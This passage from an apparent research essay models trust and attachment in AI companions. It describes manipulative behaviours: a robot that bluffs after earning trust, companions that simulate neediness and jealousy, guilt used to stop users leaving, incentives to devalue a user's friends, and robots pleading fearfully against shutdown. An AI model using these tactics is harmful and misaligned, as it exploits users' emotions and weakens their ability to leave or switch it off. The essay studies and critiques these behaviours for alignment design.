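Calibration measures whether the user's trust is accurate, which the counterfactual can't show because it only traces where the trust came from. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) defines trust as appropriate when a person believes an AI is as trustworthy as it actually is, and as over-trust when she believes it is more trustworthy than that. By this definition, the user trusts the accurate assistant too little and the charming one too much. Her trust in the middling assistant is exactly right, although a fifth of it comes from warmth. If that assistant became warmer without becoming more reliable, she would start to over-trust it.

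An average can hide poor calibration. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time but does better on some kinds of cases than others, so a user who learns the pattern can trust it where it does well. Suppose an assistant is right about recipes 90% of the time and drug doses 10% of the time. A user who expects it to be right half the time on both is calibrated on average but trusts it far too much about doses.

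Jacovi and colleagues also argue that trust in an AI is always trust that it will keep some contract, and that anyone discussing trust should specify the contract. An assistant's warmth is reasonable evidence that it will respond kindly, so trust gained through warmth is not always a mistake. But warmth is poor evidence that the assistant knows tax law. A model of an assistant that people use for both tax advice and emotional support therefore needs at least two trust nodes.

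Trust gained through reliability can also be part of a manipulation. The robot that bluffed had first carried plates honestly for several evenings, so neither calibration nor the counterfactual about warmth would have exposed it before then. A designer also needs to know how the AI behaves once the person trusts it, which the diagram can show as an arrow from trust to the AI's next replies. An auditor could test for this effect by asking the AI the same question after two histories, one in which the user seems wary and one in which she seems trusting. An honest assistant might explain itself more to the wary user, but it shouldn't be wrong more often with the trusting one.

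### What a single preference variable leaves out

A richer state can record shared history. In *Love for Believable AI*, Cochinescu (2026) designs a chatbot that stores each user's past messages, estimated preferences, shared references, turn count and a "trust" score. Users with higher scores and longer histories get more unprompted messages and longer replies, above a minimum that everyone gets. The score never falls, and it rises by up to 0.04 per turn, depending on the length of the user's message and whether it mentions something she and the chatbot share. A user who keeps writing long complaints about the chatbot's mistakes would raise the score by 0.028 per message, from 0 to above 0.5 in 18 messages.

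Cochinescu says that this score is not psychological trust, and the paper reports no data from people. Still, the design shows that remembering more does not help if the model uses the wrong rule for updating trust. Memory made little difference in the trial, but one of Chen and Hiniker's participants felt that her companion cared because he brought up small details she had mentioned long before. Some of their participants had been with a companion for over a year, so shared history may matter more in longer relationships.

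**Apparent reciprocity.** A companion can comfort users and also seem to need them. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants told his companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life improved. He asked what was worrying it. Another participant's companion seemed not to believe that she loved it, so she kept swearing that she did.

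A modeller can add a variable for how strongly a user feels that the AI needs her, and should keep it separate from her belief that the AI has feelings. One man said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, but he was still deeply moved when she wished she could cook for him. If a user also asks why the AI is expressing a need, the model has to include her reasoning about the AI's motives, as Losey and Sadigh's game does, and not just an extra variable.

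**Guilt about leaving.** De Freitas argues that simulated distress makes leaving harder in two ways, because the user gives up a source of comfort and feels she is abandoning someone who needs care. Suppose keeping an app would leave her 3 points worse off over the next year, not counting the pain of parting. If parting would cause her 2 points of grief, she leaves. If the app pleads with her and adds 2 points of guilt, she stays, although she is no more attached than before. A company that looked only at retention could wrongly conclude that she stayed because she was satisfied.

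A richer state can handle this by including how hard it would be for her to leave and an outcome in which she has left. It also needs to let the length of the relationship vary, since many of the models run for a fixed number of steps. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) point out that relationships with AI have no natural endpoint. They suggest designing one, as with some Tamagotchi virtual pets, which grow up, find a partner and leave without dying.

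Knox and colleagues also describe an "empathic shutdown problem", in which people refuse to switch off an AI they believe is dangerous because they feel for it. They cite an experiment in which people left a small robot on more often if it objected fearfully to being turned off. Much of their paper consists of hypotheses, but this one exposes a gap in the off-switch game, because people can find it hard to switch off a robot even when it is entirely willing to let them.

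**Effects on other relationships.** A companion can compete with a user's friends by making those friends seem worse. Suppose the chance that she spends an evening with the companion is σ(c − f), where c is how much she values its company, f is how much she values her friends' company, and σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model. Lowering f by 1 increases that chance as much as raising c by 1. An AI rewarded for time spent may therefore have an instrumental control incentive on her friendships, which a model without f can't represent. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants called her boyfriend her "boy best friend" when talking to her companion, because it had reacted jealously to the word "boyfriend".

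Adding f to the state covers what she loses herself, but not her boyfriend, who has his own preferences and may react to the companion. Kanwal and Tran say that when people's preferences shape one another, a designer can't solve the problem by optimising for each person separately. The formalism must include more than one person to capture these effects.

Knox and colleagues distinguish serving what a person wants now from serving what she wants to want. Their example is giving a cigarette to someone who wants one but also wants to stop smoking. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking users about this directly. A platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later whether they approve of how they have changed.

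A richer state can store these answers, but they can't rule out a policy unless the objective changes. The objective must also specify which answer counts if a user dreaded the bond before it formed and welcomes it now. Kanwal and Tran's "reflective endorsement" limits how dissatisfied a person may be with what has happened, judged by her preferences at the end. On its own, it has the same weakness as final reward, since an AI can satisfy it by changing her until she approves. A record of what she wanted before the bond formed would help, but if that record always overrode her later preferences, her changes of mind would never count.

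The provider of an AI companion can alter or withdraw it. A model can represent withdrawal as a random event by adding a variable. If the chance is 3% a month, for instance, a user has about a 52% chance of losing her companion within two years. An extra variable is not enough if the provider's decisions depend on how attached she is. If leaving would make her 5 points worse off, she will accept a price rise that makes her almost 5 points worse off, so the provider can charge her more because she is attached.

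Namvarpour and colleagues describe how a company's control over the model, its memory and the subscription can turn emotional attachment into technical and economic dependence. They recommend letting users control the AI's memory and take their data elsewhere. A model of this problem needs to include the provider as a second decision-maker with its own utility. Kanwal and Tran partly do this by separating the AI's actions from the interaction structure that designers and institutions set, but they don't model what those institutions gain.

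### Governing influence or removing the incentive

Kanwal and Tran argue that AI will inevitably shape what people want, so designers should govern that influence. Farquhar and colleagues instead try to design agents that have no incentive to influence the delicate parts of a person. According to Carroll, Chan and colleagues, some researchers would count all intentional influence as manipulation.

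That last position is too broad. A system that chooses the order of maths exercises is supposed to change what students believe, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues say it would be useless if it didn't pursue that incentive. Students can also ask for this influence. Removing incentives doesn't prevent side effects or manipulation that has other causes. Language models can pick up manipulative habits by imitating novels and internet text, even if their training never rewards those habits.

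Kanwal and Tran also criticise ParetoUD, the rule that allows a policy only if every version of the person finds it at least as good as inaction. They say that inaction always qualifies, so the rule would often recommend it. Inaction does always qualify, but another qualifying policy may be better. In the example of the person choosing between cooking and teaching, ParetoUD favours helping. Carroll, Foote and colleagues themselves make a better criticism, that inaction may be the only policy that qualifies when the versions disagree strongly.

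Governing an AI's influence requires deciding how to measure preferences, how much influence to allow and which baseline to use. Kanwal and Tran leave these questions open and describe them as partly moral choices. A limit on influence also leaves the incentive in place, because an assistant that maximises ratings within the limit has a reason to use all the influence it is allowed on whatever raises ratings most.

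Their proposal therefore depends on its other limits. One of these, epistemic integrity, requires that an AI not be expected to increase a person's factual errors in beliefs that shape her preferences. Over-trust is such an error if the belief is about how often the assistant is right. Suppose the charming assistant is right half the time, and its warmth raises the user's estimate of its reliability from 0.40 to 0.76. Her error grows from 0.10 to 0.26, so the rule forbids the change. For the accurate assistant, warmth raises her estimate from 0.72 to 0.76 when the truth is 0.90, which the rule allows because her error shrinks. The rule therefore separates the two cases without a comparison to what would have happened if the assistant didn't exist.

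But the rule doesn't apply to attachment, because fondness isn't a factual error. Kanwal and Tran also say that an AI should preserve a person's future options when it is unsure what she really wants, and this limit may help more. For a companion app, it could mean making it easy to leave, by not using guilt to keep her and by letting her take her data elsewhere. A designer could do this without deciding how attached she ought to be.

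Designers can combine the two approaches by applying them to different paths. A tutor needs the path from reliability through trust to its reward, so its designer has to govern that path. An assistant can do its job without being rewarded for making people attached, so its developer can leave measures such as retention out of the reward and limit the attachment that arises anyway. The choice is harder for a companion app, because attachment may be part of what users want.

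Removing the incentive from the AI may still leave the provider with one. A company that drops retention from its chatbot's reward but releases whichever version retains the most users has only moved the incentive to the release decision.
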